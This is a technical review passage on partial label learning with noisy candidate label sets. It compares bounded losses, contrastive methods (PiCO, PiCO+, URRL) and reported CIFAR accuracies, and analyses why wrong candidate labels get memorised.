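On CIFAR-100, each increase of 0.1 in the noise rate η lowers accuracy by 5 to 9 points, whereas on CIFAR-10 accuracy collapses after η = 0.2. The true label is also harder to distinguish by frequency on CIFAR-10. At η = 0.4, a CIFAR-10 image's candidate set includes the true label 60% of the time and any given wrong label 50% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the true label is still ten times as common as any given wrong label even at η = 0.5.

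Results also vary widely between runs near the collapse. PRODEN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.4 has a standard deviation of 13.29 points over five runs with different random seeds. That fits the earlier finding that the network's initial predictions influence which wrong candidate it learns.

*Robust Representation Learning for Unreliable Partial Label Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a much milder decline for PiCO, which still reached 82.31% at *q* = 0.5 and a nominal noise rate of 0.3. However, the actual noise rate under their flip procedure may be only 15%. The result would then be consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, who measured 87.79% at 10% noise and 80.07% at 20%. PRODEN doesn't fit this explanation, because it reached only 51.69% in the same test. Shi and colleagues stopped each run after 25 epochs without improvement on validation images, which may have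 ended PRODEN's training too early, but other differences in training could be responsible.

### Compact clusters with the wrong images in them

Before classifying an image, a network represents it as a vector called an embedding. A network that has learned the classes well places images of the same class close together. Researchers often check this with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a flat plot so that close neighbours stay close, and colour each point by its true class.

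Wang and colleagues made such plots for CIFAR-10 with *q* = 0.5 and η = 0.2. They report that PiCO forms compact clusters despite the noisy sets, but both PiCO and PRODEN severely overfit wrong labels, so in a plot coloured by true class, a tight cluster for one class also contains images of others. PiCO+, which adds defences against noisy sets, forms compact, distinct clusters. Test accuracy in this setting is 80.07% for PiCO, 77.15% for PRODEN and 92.59% for PiCO+.

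PiCO's clusters can be compact and wrong because its training rewards compactness around the predicted class. Let $S_j$ be the group of $n_j$ images with predicted label *j*, and let $\mu_j$ be the mean of their embeddings $g(x)$, which all have length one. Wang and colleagues show that one part of PiCO's loss is, up to constants, the spread of each group around its mean, added up over the classes. For one class the spread is

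$$\sum_{x \in S_j} \|g(x) - \mu_j\|^2 = n_j\left(1 - \|\mu_j\|^2\right)$$

A group's spread is zero when all its embeddings point in the same direction, whatever the images show. PiCO picks each image's predicted label from its candidate set, so every noisy example, whose candidate set lacks the true label, is in a wrong group. At η = 0.2, training pulls the embeddings of about a fifth of the images towards the wrong centre, and the loss falls as they get closer to it. The same process forms compact clusters on clean candidate sets, where PiCO reaches 93.58% accuracy, so compactness alone can't distinguish overfitting to wrong labels from learning the right ones.

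### What t-SNE plots cannot show

A t-SNE plot preserves neighbourhoods but not cluster sizes or the distances between clusters, and its layout depends on the settings and the random start. When thousands of points overlap, a reader can't estimate how many images are in the wrong cluster. The plot also can't show whether an image is in the wrong cluster because the network memorised a wrong label or because the image is hard to recognise.

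Researchers' descriptions of these plots don't match accuracy well either. Shi and colleagues made t-SNE plots for CIFAR-10 with both rates at 0.3 and called PiCO's embeddings "largely indistinguishable", while CR-DPLL's looked better but still overlapped. Yet PiCO had the higher test accuracy in that setting, 84.66% against CR-DPLL's 82.88%. PiCO was also more accurate there than in the experiment where Wang and colleagues found its clusters compact.

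Numerical measures avoid some of these problems. One is the similarity between an image's embedding and the class prototype, a running average of the embeddings of images currently assigned to a class. Wang and colleagues compare each image with the prototype of its most probable candidate. They expect clean images to be closer to the prototype because they dominate the average and move towards their class centres sooner. This gap should shrink as training pulls the noisy images in too.

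Their evidence that this measure finds clean examples is indirect. When they trained only on the images closest to their prototypes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from PiCO's 80.07% to 87.63%. But that run also used mixup, which trains on blends of two images and raises accuracy by itself, so selection accounts for only part of the gain.

Another measure is agreement with neighbours. For each image, Shi and colleagues find the 200 training images with the most similar embeddings and average their current label estimates, giving closer neighbours more weight. They then combine this average with the network's own prediction, weighting the two equally. If the highest-scoring class is outside the image's candidate set and its score is high enough, the set is probably wrong. Neighbours can reveal a missing label because they have their own candidate sets. For example, a donkey photograph labelled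 "mule or horse" may be surrounded by other donkeys whose sets include donkey.

Shi and colleagues added the winning class to the candidate set whenever its score passed a threshold. On CIFAR-10 with both rates at 0.3, a threshold of 0.7 gave 91.68% accuracy, compared with 88.96% without any additions. A threshold of 0.5 gave only 82.46%, which suggests that weak agreement among neighbours is unreliable.

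### Signs visible without true labels

The Bayes error, hit accuracy and coloured t-SNE plots require true labels for the training images. Validation accuracy requires true labels for fewer images. Lian and colleagues used a correctly labelled validation set to find the peak at epoch 154, and Wang and colleagues set aside a correctly labelled tenth of the training data to tune their methods. For CIFAR-10, that tenth is 5,000 images, and someone who chose candidate sets to save on annotation may not have true labels for that many.

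The margin, the distance to a prototype and neighbour agreement can all be calculated for each training image without its true label. Xu and colleagues use another such measure, the probability of the best candidate divided by that of the best label outside the set, which is below 1 exactly when the margin is negative. Choosing a cut-off is difficult. Xu and colleagues base theirs on an estimate of the noise rate, so that at η = 0.3, 30% of the images fall below it. Lian and colleagues tried fitting two bell curves to the margins, a common way to separate two groups without labels, but the curves matched the actual distributions poorly.

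Memorisation erases these signs, so it matters when they are measured. For the donkey photograph, the ratio rises from 0.33 at the start to about 16 after ten steps. High confidence also doesn't show that the classifier has found the right label. On clean sets, Wang and colleagues found that the largest weight in PiCO's pseudo-targets approached 1 on average, and they took this as evidence of successful disambiguation. But training on a noisy set can also produce a high weight for a wrong label, as it does for mule in the worked example, where the weight reaches 0.88.

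Held-out images offer a way round this, even if they have only candidate sets. The network hasn't trained on those sets, so it can't have memorised them, and one can count how often its prediction falls inside them. If its accuracy is *a* and the swap procedure produced the noise, the expected proportion on CIFAR-10 is

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\left(q + \frac{\eta}{9}\right)$$

With *q* = η = 0.3, this proportion is about 0.33 + 0.37*a*, so PiCO's fall in accuracy from 82.25% to 74.76% would lower it from 63.5% to 60.7%. The drop should be visible with 5,000 held-out images, where the standard error is about 0.7 points. But the calculation assumes that the wrong labels are random. With real annotations the drop would probably be smaller, because people who leave out "donkey" are likely to list "mule", the same class that the network wrongly predicts.

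## Loss functions that limit the influence of wrong labels

Under cross-entropy, a noisy candidate set pulls hardest on the network when the network is most confident in the true class. The earliest defence, from Lv and colleagues, changes the loss so that this pull becomes weak instead. They keep equal weights on the candidates and average a loss ℓ over them:

$$\tilde{\ell}(f(x), Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{i \in Y} \ell(f(x), i)$$

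If ℓ is cross-entropy, this is the equal-weights training described above. Lv and colleagues use a bounded loss, which can't exceed a fixed value no matter how wrong the prediction is.

### Three bounded losses

For a label *i* to which the network gives probability $f_i$, the main options are mean absolute error (MAE), mean squared error (MSE) and generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

$$\ell_{\text{MAE}} = 2(1 - f_i), \qquad \ell_{\text{MSE}} = 1 - 2f_i + \sum_{k=1}^{C} f_k^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - f_i^{\,r}}{r}$$

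MAE adds up the absolute differences between the network's output and a vector with a 1 for label *i* and zeros elsewhere, and MSE adds up the squared differences. Neither can exceed 2. GCE has a setting *r* between 0 and 1 and can't exceed 1/*r*. It approaches cross-entropy as *r* approaches 0, and at *r* = 1 it is half the MAE. (Papers usually call this setting *q*, which here means the partial rate.)

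For MAE and GCE, the gradient on the class scores is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on $f_i$. Writing $e_j$ for 1 if *j* is the labelled class and 0 otherwise,

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_j} = f_j - e_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{MAE}}}{\partial z_j} = 2f_i\,(f_j - e_j), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{GCE}}}{\partial z_j} = f_i^{\,r}\,(f_j - e_j)$$

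When the network gives a label a very low probability, $f_i$ and the gradient are both close to zero. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes up the labelled class, assuming that one other class has all the remaining probability.

| Loss | $f_i$ = 0.5 | $f_i$ = 0.1 | $f_i$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| GCE, *r* = 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| MSE | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
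| MAE | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

### The effect on a candidate set

The average MAE over a candidate set $Y$ equals $2 - 2P/|Y|$, where *P* is the total probability that the network gives to the candidates. Its gradient is PRODEN's gradient multiplied by $2P/|Y|$. So MAE moves the scores in the same direction as PRODEN, but only weakly when the network gives most of the probability to a label outside the set.

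For the donkey photograph with the candidates mule and horse, *P* and the factor are both 0.30, which reduces the downward push on the donkey score from 0.60 to 0.18. A clean photograph with the candidates donkey and horse pushes the score up by 0.18, so one clean image cancels one noisy image, whereas under PRODEN it takes 2.3 clean images.

The difference grows as the network improves. Suppose it gives donkey 0.95, mule 0.03, and horse and deer 0.01 each. Under PRODEN, it would take about 24 clean images to cancel the noisy one. Under averaged MAE, a clean image and the noisy one push the donkey score in opposite directions by the same amount, 0.038, so one clean image is still enough. Since most donkey photographs have clean sets, the network should learn to classify them as donkeys.

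Averaged MAE still allows feedback within a candidate set. Its gradient has the same direction as PRODEN's, so if mule starts with a higher probability than horse, training widens the gap. On clean sets, being able to favor one candidate helps. Lv and colleagues point out that averaged cross-entropy grows without limit as any candidate's probability approaches zero, so the network has to keep some probability on the wrong candidates. With a bounded loss, those probabilities can fall to zero.

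MSE and GCE with *r* below 1 are in between. Like cross-entropy, both are lowest for a single set when the candidates share the probability equally, but they only weakly discourage a confident prediction.

### When the right classifier still has the lowest loss

Lv and colleagues also proved when training on noisy sets leads to the right classifier. Their argument depends on how much weight each label gets on average. In the averaged loss, a label has weight 1/|*Y*| if it is in the set and zero otherwise. For images of class *y*, let *a* be the average weight of the true label and *b* the average weight of each wrong label, assuming that all wrong labels are equally likely. The expected loss is then

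$$a\,\ell(f, y) + b \sum_{i \neq y} \ell(f, i) = (a - b)\,\ell(f, y) + b \sum_{i=1}^{C} \ell(f, i)$$

A loss is symmetric if the last sum is the same for every prediction. MAE is symmetric because the probabilities add up to one, which makes the sum always 2*C* − 2. With a symmetric loss, the last term is constant, so if *a* is greater than *b*, any classifier that minimises the loss on true labels also minimises the loss on candidate sets.

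The condition *a* > *b* limits the noise, and the limit depends on how the sets arise:

- If annotators mistake one class for another and then add wrong labels uniformly, Lv and colleagues require a flipping probability below (*C* − 1)/*C*, or 90% for ten classes. The partial rate doesn't affect this limit.
- If all clean sets are equally likely and so are all noisy ones, the noise rate must be below 50%.
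- For the swap procedure, the same calculation gives η < 1 − *q*/(1 − (1 − *q*)^*C*), ignoring the rare sets that contain every class. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 85% at *q* = 0.1, 69% at *q* = 0.3 and 50% at *q* = 0.5.

The first limit is the same as the limit for single noisy labels. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) proves the single-label version and shows that the guarantee fails exactly at the limit, where the labels carry no information about the true class and every classifier has the same expected loss.

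When wrong labels are not equally likely, the theorem also requires that the classes be perfectly separable and that the true label's average weight exceed that of every wrong label.

For a bounded loss that isn't symmetric, the sum over all classes can vary between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*. With uniform noise, the resulting classifier's expected loss on true labels exceeds the best possible value by at most

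$$\frac{b}{a - b}\,(U - L)$$

With ten classes, *U* − *L* is 9 for MSE and about 1.4 for GCE with *r* = 0.7. Under the swap procedure with η = 0.3, the bound for GCE is 0.22 at *q* = 0.1, which is informative because GCE can reach 1.43. At *q* = 0.5 the bound is 3.1, which is uninformative because it exceeds that maximum. Annotators' errors are not uniform, and the guarantee is weaker without uniform noise. Lv and colleagues note in the journal version of their paper that it then limits only the loss on the candidate sets and doesn't guarantee accuracy on true labels.

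All these results describe the exact minimiser of the expected loss, which means the limit of infinite data, as *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) explains for single labels. In this limit, cross-entropy would also predict the right class under uniform noise, because its minimiser gives each class its average weight, which is largest for the true class. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why cross-entropy does so much worse in practice. The gradients explain this better, because they affect how quickly a network memorises a finite training set.

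### Accuracy on noisy sets

Experiments by Lv and colleagues support that explanation. They trained a 12-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs without early stopping, flipping 30% of the labels and then adding wrong ones with *q* = 0.1. Averaged cross-entropy reached 53.13% accuracy, MSE 63.30%, MAE 68.88% and GCE 71.65%. The bounded losses also helped on clean sets, where MAE reached 86.65% and cross-entropy 72.82%.

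A larger network widened the accuracy gap between cross-entropy and MAE. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, 30% of the candidate sets were replaced with their complements, as a spammer might do. Moving from a linear model to a five-layer network lowered cross-entropy's accuracy from 43.83% to 25.76% but raised MAE's from 76.40% to 82.41%. The extra capacity apparently helped the network memorise candidates when trained with cross-entropy and learn the classes when trained with MAE.

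Bounded losses reduce memorisation of wrong labels but don't prevent it. In the learning curves, MAE stayed flattest after its peak, while the others overfitted slightly in difficult settings. With early stopping, the averaged bounded loss reached 76.72% on the same CIFAR-10 task, compared with 73.05% for PRODEN. For single noisy labels, *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that accuracy with GCE and with a newer asymmetric loss rises quickly, then levels off or falls in several noise settings as the network gradually fits the wrong labels.

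Lv and colleagues also used averaged MAE as a warm-up, training with it for 20 epochs before switching to PRODEN's usual objective, so that PRODEN would start from better predictions. Its best accuracy rose from 73.05% to 75.99%, and its final accuracy rose from 64.59% to 66.86%. Accuracy still fell by about nine percentage points after its peak, so a better start evidently doesn't stop cross-entropy from memorising wrong candidates later.

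### Underfitting with many classes

A small gradient is useful when the label is wrong. But the network also assigns a low probability to a correct label if it hasn't learned the class yet, and the formula reduces both gradients equally.

At the start of training, the network gives every class a probability of about 1/*C*. The factor $2P/|Y|$ is then about 2/*C*, whatever the size of the candidate set. This is 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100, where the first steps are therefore 50 times smaller than PRODEN's. A higher learning rate could compensate at first, but it might be too high later, when the factor has grown for the images the network has learned.

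Lian and colleagues tested robust losses at η = 0.3 as baselines for IRNet, their method for repairing candidate sets. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Symmetric cross-entropy isn't symmetric in the theorem's sense, because it adds ordinary cross-entropy to a multiple of MAE, which makes it unbounded.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.03 | CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.05 |
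|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 89.82 | 76.42 | 18.27 | 19.26 |
| MSE | 86.16 | 71.25 | 51.47 | 29.26 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 89.04 | 59.45 | 27.00 | 18.63 |
| GCE | 88.77 | 77.95 | 57.95 | 41.23 |

MAE is the best of the four on CIFAR-10 at *q* = 0.1, but on CIFAR-100 it reaches only 21.97% even at *q* = 0.01, because training doesn't get near the loss's minimum. The noise can't be the reason. At that setting the true label's average weight is about 0.44 and each wrong label's is about 0.006, so the theorem's condition holds easily and the minimum is the right one.

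GCE does better than MAE because its gradient shrinks less. With *r* = 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the factor that scales its gradient starts at 0.1, five times that of MAE. But its accuracy still falls from 57.95% to 41.23% as *q* rises from 0.03 to 0.05 and the average set grows from four labels to six. PiCO loses less than half a percentage point between the same settings, so the larger sets still contain enough information to learn from. GCE's accuracy may fall because it encourages the model to spread probability over all the candidates. The tuning may also contribute, since Lian and colleagues tried only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for *r*, and a lower value might have suited 100 classes better.

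Recent work has also tried replacing the fixed formula with a learned one. *Robust Partial-Label Learning by Leveraging Class Activation Values* (2025) introduces RobustPll, which learns the candidates' weights together with an estimate of their uncertainty and gives uncertain labels less influence. It still assumes that one candidate is correct, so it addresses wrong labels in a set but not sets that omit the true label.

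### Why the published scores disagree

Shi and colleagues tested averaged MAE as a baseline for UPLLRS, their method for separating clean examples from noisy ones, and got much lower scores on CIFAR-10. The table compares MAE's accuracy in three papers at a nominal noise rate of 30%.

| Source | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | 89.82 | 76.42 |
| Lv and colleagues, without early stopping | 68.88 | 51.96 |
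| Shi and colleagues | 77.75 | 27.88 |

(The second figure for Lv and colleagues comes from the spammer procedure, in which each wrong label appears in about half of the original sets.)

The difference between the noise procedures would lead one to expect the opposite result. At *q* = 0.5, the real noise rate may be only 15% under the flip procedure of Shi and colleagues, half the rate under the procedure of Lian and colleagues.

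Noise also explains little of averaged MAE's low score. In their UPLLRS tests, at *q* = 0.5 and a nominal noise rate of only 10%, Shi and colleagues report 31.62% accuracy for averaged MAE and 73.30% for PRODEN. Lv and colleagues got 66.86% from MAE with clean candidate sets of about the same size. The network trained with averaged MAE in the UPLLRS tests probably failed to learn, rather than memorising wrong labels.

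Their early stopping may be responsible, because ending a run after 25 epochs without improvement disadvantages a loss that makes training slow. Under MAE, the average pull towards the true class is proportional to *a* − *b*, which in their data falls from about 0.41 at *q* = 0.1 to 0.07 at *q* = 0.5. Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of images, may also have contributed. Shi and colleagues don't include averaged MAE in their list of methods that received strong augmentation.

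The high scores from Lian and colleagues are also hard to interpret. They define each loss only for a single label and don't say how they applied it to a candidate set. If they weighted the candidates by the network's predictions, they tested a different method from the one Lv and colleagues proposed. They may also have trained the robust losses with a stronger network or better augmentation than most of the other baselines. On Kuzushiji-MNIST at *q* = 0.1, all four losses score between 96.5% and 97.6%, close to PiCO's 96.53%. Every other partial label method scores below 85%, and a change of loss alone is unlikely to produce such a gap.

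At *q* = 0.1, the 77.75% from Shi and colleagues is close to the 76.72% that Lv and colleagues obtained with early stopping, so it is probably a fair estimate for a plainly trained network, although the two papers share two authors. At *q* = 0.5, 27.88% looks too low to represent the method.

The two papers nearly agree on CIFAR-100. Shi and colleagues report MAE scores of 17.56% at *q* = 0.01 and 21.45% at *q* = 0.05, and Lian and colleagues report 21.97% and 19.26%. MAE therefore fails with 100 classes in both setups. Shi and colleagues tested no other bounded loss, so their CIFAR-100 results provide little evidence about GCE, which scored two to three times as high as MAE in Lian and colleagues' paper.

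## Contrastive training and class prototypes

A bounded loss reduces the effect of a wrong label, but it acts only on the network's output. Contrastive training acts on the embeddings, moving those of related images together and the rest apart. PiCO, which Wang and colleagues first presented in 2022, introduced contrastive training to partial label learning. It also uses the embeddings to choose which candidate label to treat as true. Its successor, PiCO+, keeps both techniques and adds defences against noisy candidate sets.

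### How PiCO compares images

PiCO makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of every training image. One view goes through the query network, which shares its convolutional layers with the classifier and outputs an embedding of 128 numbers. The other goes through the key network, a copy of the query network whose weights slowly track the query network's weights with a momentum of 0.999. PiCO scales all embeddings to length one, so the dot product of any two measures how closely their directions agree.

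A batch of 256 images offers too few comparisons, especially with 100 classes. PiCO therefore keeps the latest 8,192 key embeddings in a queue. Because the key network changes slowly, embeddings from earlier steps are still comparable with new ones. The queue and the two views of the current batch together form a pool of about 8,700 embeddings.

Let *u* be an image's query embedding, *A* the rest of the pool, and $A^+$ the positives, the embeddings that should end up close to *u*. The contrastive loss for the image is

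$$L_{\text{cont}} = -\frac{1}{|A^+|} \sum_{v \in A^+} \log \frac{e^{u \cdot v/\tau}}{\sum_{w \in A} e^{u \cdot w/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between higher and lower similarities. At PiCO's value of 0.07, an embedding with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 300 times as much in the denominator's sum as one with a similarity of 0.5.

With ordinary labels, the positives would be all images of the same class. PiCO has only candidate sets, so it uses the classifier's most probable candidate as the image's predicted label. The image's positives are all embeddings in the pool with the same predicted label, roughly 870 on CIFAR-10 and 87 on CIFAR-100. The training loss is the classification loss plus half the contrastive loss.

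PiCO also keeps a prototype $\mu_c$ for each class *c*. Whenever an image has the predicted label *c*, its embedding moves the prototype slightly:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \text{normalise}(0.99\,\mu_c + 0.01\,u)$$

The candidate whose prototype is closest to the image then gains weight in the pseudo-target. The classifier's predictions therefore determine the positives, which shape the clusters used to set the classifier's next training targets.

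This works well on clean sets. On CIFAR-10 with *q* = 0.5, Wang and colleagues kept the pseudo-targets at equal weights and found that adding the contrastive loss alone raised accuracy by 8.04 points. The full method was nearly as accurate as a network trained contrastively on the true labels.

### How a noisy set misdirects the comparison

The contrastive loss is a cross-entropy in which the pool's embeddings take the place of the classes. Its gradient has the same form as before. Writing $p_v$ for the fraction inside the logarithm, the derivative with respect to the similarity $u \cdot v$ is

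$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(p_v - t_v\right), \qquad t_v = \frac{1}{|A^+|} \ \text{ for } v \in A^+, \qquad t_v = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

For the donkey photograph with the candidates mule and horse, PiCO predicts mule, so the positives are the images it currently classifies as mules. Correctly identified donkeys have a target of zero. The loss pushes the photograph hardest away from the embeddings most similar to it, which are those of the other donkeys if the network has learned anything about donkeys.

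Noisy images also harm training on clean ones, because they appear among the clean images' positives. Suppose PiCO picks the true label from every clean set, and the noisy images are spread evenly over the wrong classes. At η = 0.2, 80% of the labels in each group are then correct, but only about 0.8² = 64% of the positive pairs show the same class. At η = 0.4 the figure falls to 38%, so most positive pairs train the network to pull together images of different classes.

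That may be why contrastive training alone gives little protection on CIFAR-10. At *q* = 0.5, PiCO's lead over PRODEN shrinks from 5.8 points on clean sets to 2.9 at η = 0.2.

### The clustering argument and its assumption

Wang and colleagues explain PiCO's success on clean sets as a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting a model when a variable is hidden, in this case the true label. The expectation step estimates the true label's probabilities under the current model, and the maximisation step refits the model as if those estimates were right. In exact EM, no round lowers the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed data.

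The likelihood depends on how candidate sets arise. The paper assumes that

$$p(Y \mid y) = h(Y) \ \text{ for } y \in Y, \qquad p(Y \mid y) = 0 \ \text{ for } y \notin Y$$

In words, every label in the set is equally likely to have generated it, and no label outside the set can have done so. For any weights $\pi_j$ on the candidates that add up to one, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood of an image and its set:

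$$\log p(x, Y) \;\ge\; \sum_{j \in Y} \pi_j \log \frac{p(x, j)}{\pi_j} + \log h(Y)$$

The bound is exact when $\pi_j$ is the probability of class *j* given the image, rescaled to sum to 1 over the candidate set. PRODEN computes its target the same way. PiCO estimates the probabilities with its classifier and then puts all the weight on the most probable candidate, which assigns each image to one cluster.

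For the maximisation step, the paper assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, and that all classes are equally common. Let $n_j$ of the *n* images belong to cluster *j*, with mean embedding $\mu_j$ (here the plain average, not scaled to length one). Maximising the bound then amounts to maximising $R_2$ below, while the part of the contrastive loss that attracts positives maximises $R_1$:

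$$R_1 = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n} \|\mu_j\|^2 \;\le\; R_2 = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n} \|\mu_j\|$$

The inequality holds because an average of vectors of length one can't be longer than one. The two quantities are close when the clusters are tight. For example, if every mean has length 0.9, $R_1$ is 0.81 and $R_2$ is 0.90. Tightening the clusters therefore raises the likelihood, at least approximately.

The argument is looser than exact EM. It assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, and it leaves out the part of the loss that pushes images apart. The assignments also come from the classifier's output layer instead of the clusters themselves, so EM's guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

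Noisy examples violate the assumption that a candidate set omitting the true label has zero probability. The donkey photograph, for instance, has the candidate set {mule, horse}. The expectation step must assign it to one of those two classes, and the maximisation step then moves it towards that class's cluster. The likelihood rises, but under a false model, so further rounds only reinforce the error.

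A model that allowed for noise would replace the zero with a small probability. For the swap procedure, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi_j \propto (1-\eta)\, f_j(x) \ \text{ for } j \in Y, \qquad \pi_j \propto \eta\,\frac{|Y|}{C - |Y|}\, f_j(x) \ \text{ for } j \notin Y$$

With four classes and two candidates, these factors are 0.7 and 0.3, as in the worked example. On CIFAR-10 with four candidates and η = 0.3, they are 0.7 and 0.2, so a class outside the candidate set would be chosen if the network gave it more than 3.5 times the probability of the most probable candidate.

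### What PiCO+ does with suspect images

PiCO+ divides the images more crudely, treating those close to the prototype of their leading candidate label as clean. It runs PiCO on these images and uses only them to update the prototypes. For the rest, it treats all *C* classes as candidates.

At a noise rate of η = 0.2, PiCO+ sets aside 40% of the images as suspect, twice as many as are noisy, so at least half of the suspect images have the true label in their candidate sets. If PiCO+ could identify noisy sets with certainty, it would do better to rule out the labels in them.

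PiCO+ trains on the suspect images with three additional losses. One repeats the contrastive loss but chooses positives by the class that is most probable among all classes. The donkey photograph would have other donkeys as its positives, because its probability for donkey is 0.60. This loss covers the whole dataset, but images in the clean group still use their leading candidate.

The prediction may be wrong, so another contrastive loss uses nearest neighbours as positives, taking the 16 closest embeddings on CIFAR-10 and the 5 closest on CIFAR-100, where the pool contains far fewer images of each class. Choosing neighbours requires no labels, but earlier training on labels has shaped the embeddings, so the neighbours aren't fully independent evidence. They are also of little use while the embeddings are poor, and Wang and colleagues switch this loss on only after 100 epochs.

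The last loss trains the classifier on a guessed label. PiCO+ compares the image with all the prototypes and converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$s'_j = \frac{e^{u \cdot \mu_j/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{u \cdot \mu_c/\tau}}$$

At τ = 0.07, a small lead in similarity is enough for a confident guess, whether or not the guess is right. If the donkey photograph had similarities of 0.7 to the donkey prototype, 0.6 to mule, 0.5 to horse and 0.3 to deer, the guess would be 77% donkey and 18% mule.

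### Why the suspect images get a small weight

The complete loss is

$$L = L_{\text{mix}} + \alpha L_{\text{clean}} + \beta\,(L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{kNN}} + L_{\text{guess}}), \qquad \alpha = 2, \quad \beta = 0.1$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is PiCO's loss on the clean group, the terms in brackets are the three losses just described, and $L_{\text{mix}}$ is a mixup loss on blended images. The clean group's loss thus has twenty times the weight of each loss in brackets.

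Wang and colleagues keep β small to avoid confirmation bias. Each wrong guess pulls an image into the wrong cluster, which also blurs the clusters that PiCO+ uses to tell clean images from noisy ones. Raising β on CIFAR-10 with *q* = 0.5 and η = 0.2 severely reduced accuracy and made it vary more between runs. The trend was similar but much milder on CIFAR-100.

The low β limits the influence of the guessed labels less than it seems to. The mixup loss, which has a weight of 1, uses the same guesses for suspect images, so they affect the classifier whatever the value of β.

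Wang and colleagues ran ablations, removing one component at a time, with *q* = 0.5 for CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.05 for CIFAR-100, and η = 0.2 for both. On CIFAR-10, training on the suspect images as well as the selected ones raised accuracy by about five points. Every component improved accuracy, neighbour positives and mixup the most. Mixup added 2.92 points on CIFAR-10. Positives from predictions helped more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, perhaps because predictions over ten classes are more often right. Using too many neighbours lowered accuracy slightly, since the more distant ones often belong to other classes.

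PiCO+'s advantage over PiCO grows with the noise. On CIFAR-10 at η = 0.4, PiCO's accuracy drops sharply, while PiCO+ reaches about 76%, which is 41.50 points higher. On CIFAR-100 at η = 0.5, the difference is 24.99 points.

PiCO+'s results on other datasets are more mixed. On Flowers-102, a collection of 102 similar-looking kinds of flower, it beat PRODEN by 19.07 points at η = 0.2. But on 100 classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it beat generalised cross-entropy by only 3.74 points with *q* = 0.1 and η = 0.2. That is a small gain for a method that needs two networks, a queue and five loss terms, since generalised cross-entropy only changes the loss formula.

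### Comparing images with prototypes only

In 2023, Shi and colleagues proposed URRL, a different contrastive method designed from the start for noisy candidate label sets. It compares each image with the *C* class prototypes instead of thousands of other images, so it doesn't need a queue or a key network.

URRL also splits each image's contribution to the class prototypes according to its current label weights $l_c$, whereas PiCO counts the image only toward its predicted class. In URRL, a photograph with weights of 0.67 for mule and 0.33 for horse contributes to both prototypes in those proportions. A wrong but uncertain label therefore distorts any one prototype less. URRL recomputes each prototype once per epoch as the weighted average of all the training embeddings, scaled to length one.

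With $z_c$ for the prototypes, the contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{pc}} = -\log \frac{e^{u \cdot p/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{u \cdot z_c/\tau}}, \qquad p = \sum_{c=1}^{C} l_c z_c$$

Since the weights add up to one, this equals

$$L_{\text{pc}} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} l_c \log \frac{e^{u \cdot z_c/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{u \cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

which is ordinary cross-entropy for a classifier that uses the prototypes as its weights. The familiar problem therefore returns. URRL spreads the label weights only over the current candidate set, so while donkey is missing from the set, the loss pushes the photograph away from the donkey prototype.

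URRL's classification loss doesn't avoid the problem either. It has no term for the candidates and only penalises probability on the other labels:

$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\sum_{j \notin Y} \log\,(1 - f_j(x))$$

Shi and colleagues consider the excluded labels more reliable to learn from than the ambiguous candidates. For a noisy example, however, the true class is one of the excluded labels. In the worked example, this loss pushes the donkey score down with a strength of 0.53, only slightly less than the 0.60 under PRODEN.

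The neighbour-based repair step described earlier can correct a noisy example. In the meantime, URRL makes the network less likely to fit wrong labels by applying mixup to the contrastive loss and by using a consistency loss, which trains the network to match the same label weights on a weakly and a strongly altered copy of each image.

The ablation removed these parts cumulatively at a nominal noise rate of 0.3, with *q* = 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and *q* = 0.05 on CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

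| Version of URRL | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.68 | 62.97 |
| Without set repair | 88.96 | 62.47 |
| Also without the consistency loss | 81.50 | 54.58 |
| Also without the contrastive loss and its mixup | 75.65 | 41.66 |

The contrastive loss with mixup adds 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. The experiment doesn't test the loss and mixup separately, so part of the gain may be due to mixup. Repair adds only half a point on CIFAR-100, although it is the only component that can restore a missing label.

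Even the scores in the last row are far higher than PRODEN's, which were 57.92% and 26.41% in the same settings. A gap this large doesn't follow from the gradient on a single noisy image, and its cause is unclear.

Shi and colleagues also tried to repair the EM argument. They allow the true label to change into another before the candidate set forms, so labels outside the set no longer get a probability of zero. To complete the derivation, they assume that the resulting factor is the same for every true label. Taken literally, this makes a donkey, a mule and a deer equally likely to produce the set {mule, horse}, so the set carries no information about the image. Yet the derivation still assigns each image to its best candidate. The theory therefore doesn't explain how URRL copes with noisy sets.

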